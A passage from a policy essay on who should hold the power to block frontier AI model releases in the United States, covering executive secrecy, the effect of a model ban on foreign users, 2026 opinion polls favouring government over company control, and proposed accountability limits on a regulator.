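Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. Days after Trump signed the executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Officials never published the criteria for choosing the 100 or so organisations that regained early access to Mythos 5. Legislators were not overseeing the power. House members of both parties had to ask for an explanation of the Anthropic ban and whether rival companies should expect the same, according to *Lawmakers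 demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

These facts seriously weaken the claim that the United States already has a suitable public body, but they do not show that companies should decide instead. Officials restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without any law written for the purpose, so they could do it again if Congress did nothing. A statute that created a power to block models could also limit that power, which would leave a president less room for abuse than now.

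### People without a vote

The ban on Fable 5 also cut off hospitals and companies in countries whose citizens cannot vote in American elections. RUSI observes that the ban showed even allies can lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wishes. Kahn, citing the Financial Times, writes that by August the British government was studying how much such a loss would harm the country.

If everyone at risk from a decision is entitled to a say, then foreigners are too. The philosopher Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argues that, because nobody knows in advance whom a decision will affect, this principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. No institution works that way, and an American agency would answer to Americans first.

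Foreign governments can partly protect their people. The AI Act lets the European Commission order tests of a model and restrict its sale in Europe. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified American threshold. But Europe cannot stop someone elsewhere from using the model to attack a European hospital. Shared safety standards would give other countries some influence over that risk. Talk of a race with China works against such standards by encouraging officials to exclude foreigners from the market, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026).

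Foreign users such as British hospitals have no vote in American elections, but that is a weaker argument for company control than it may seem, because they have no vote at Anthropic either. The law could at least require an American agency to consider foreign deaths in its decisions and to consult allied governments before cutting off their countries' access to a model.

### What Americans tell pollsters

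Two surveys from June 2026 come closest to measuring public opinion on who should decide. *AI Toplines* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters interviewed on 10 and 11 June, just before the ban on Fable 5. It comes from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covers 1,690 adults surveyed on 18 and 19 June, while the model was offline.

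| Poll | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Companies "could choose" government testing, or "would be required to submit them for government safety review" | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies "develop and follow their own safety standards", or the federal government "would set clear safety standards" and check them | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |
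| Verasight | "The government should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree", or companies should, "since they understand the technology better than regulators" | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Verasight | Support or oppose federal authority to block an AI system's release "if it is found to pose a risk" | Support 81%, oppose 19% |
| Verasight | Trust the US government or Anthropic more "to determine whether the model is safe" | Government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |

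The 81% is the least informative of these results because respondents could not say they were unsure and the wording assumed that someone had already found a risk. When Verasight offered "I'm not sure" in the question about the final say, a third of people chose it. Even so, more than three times as many chose government as chose the companies, with almost no difference between Democrats (53% for government) and Republicans (52%).

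The options a poll offers can reverse its result. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%. Polls like these are better evidence that people reject company control than of what they want instead.

More general surveys also find that people want government involved. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a random sample, which makes it more reliable than most online polls. Asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, 68% of adults said too little and 8% said too much. In the Anthropic survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

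People are less sure which public body they want. A Harvard and Harris poll in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that when RAND researchers asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, the most common answer was "none of the above". People who did choose more often picked partnerships between countries, or between government and business, than the US government alone. The two polls do not contradict each other, because running an AI system is different from approving its release.

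### Making the regulator accountable

An agency's power to block a model needs limits, and the original FRONTIER Act has some good ones. Each emergency order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary of Commerce would have to lift the order once the company met those conditions or the risk had passed.

De Mooy would extend the duty to give reasons so that it covers every review. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a short delay for more evidence, and use published standards to explain their choice. They would also publish the criteria that make a model subject to review, as export rules for encryption long did by specifying a key length.

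A company that lost its hearing over a FRONTIER order could challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington. Only that court could hear the first challenge, so its judges would gradually gain experience with such cases. De Mooy also wants companies to be able to appeal to a different government authority, which could be quicker than a lawsuit.

Congress would receive a copy of every order, and a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power. Its auditors would report each year on whether the private bodies that assess AI companies were still independent of the industry. De Mooy would add yearly public figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. If officials repeatedly failed to report, their power would expire unless Congress renewed it.

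The orders would also expire, but the bill doesn't limit how often the Secretary could renew a final one. The Secretary could keep a model off the market for years by making a new finding every three months. The Center for American Progress suggests letting Congress override restrictions on a model, whichever law officials used to impose them. That power would have covered the ban on Fable 5, which relied on an export law.

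Congress would find it difficult to override an order. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can reverse an official's decision only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president. A president who supported the order would veto the measure, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber. Congress could avoid this by making orders expire after, say, six months unless it votes to extend them, so that a president who wanted to keep an order in force would need congressional approval.

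Nearly all of these protections are for companies that want to release a model. People who think an agency has wrongly allowed a dangerous release would get much less help from the courts. A hospital, for example, would have to show that it faced a concrete and imminent injury before it could sue, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to act. Congress could create a public advocate with access to the confidential file and the right to contest an approval, much as consumer advocates in many American states contest electricity price increases.
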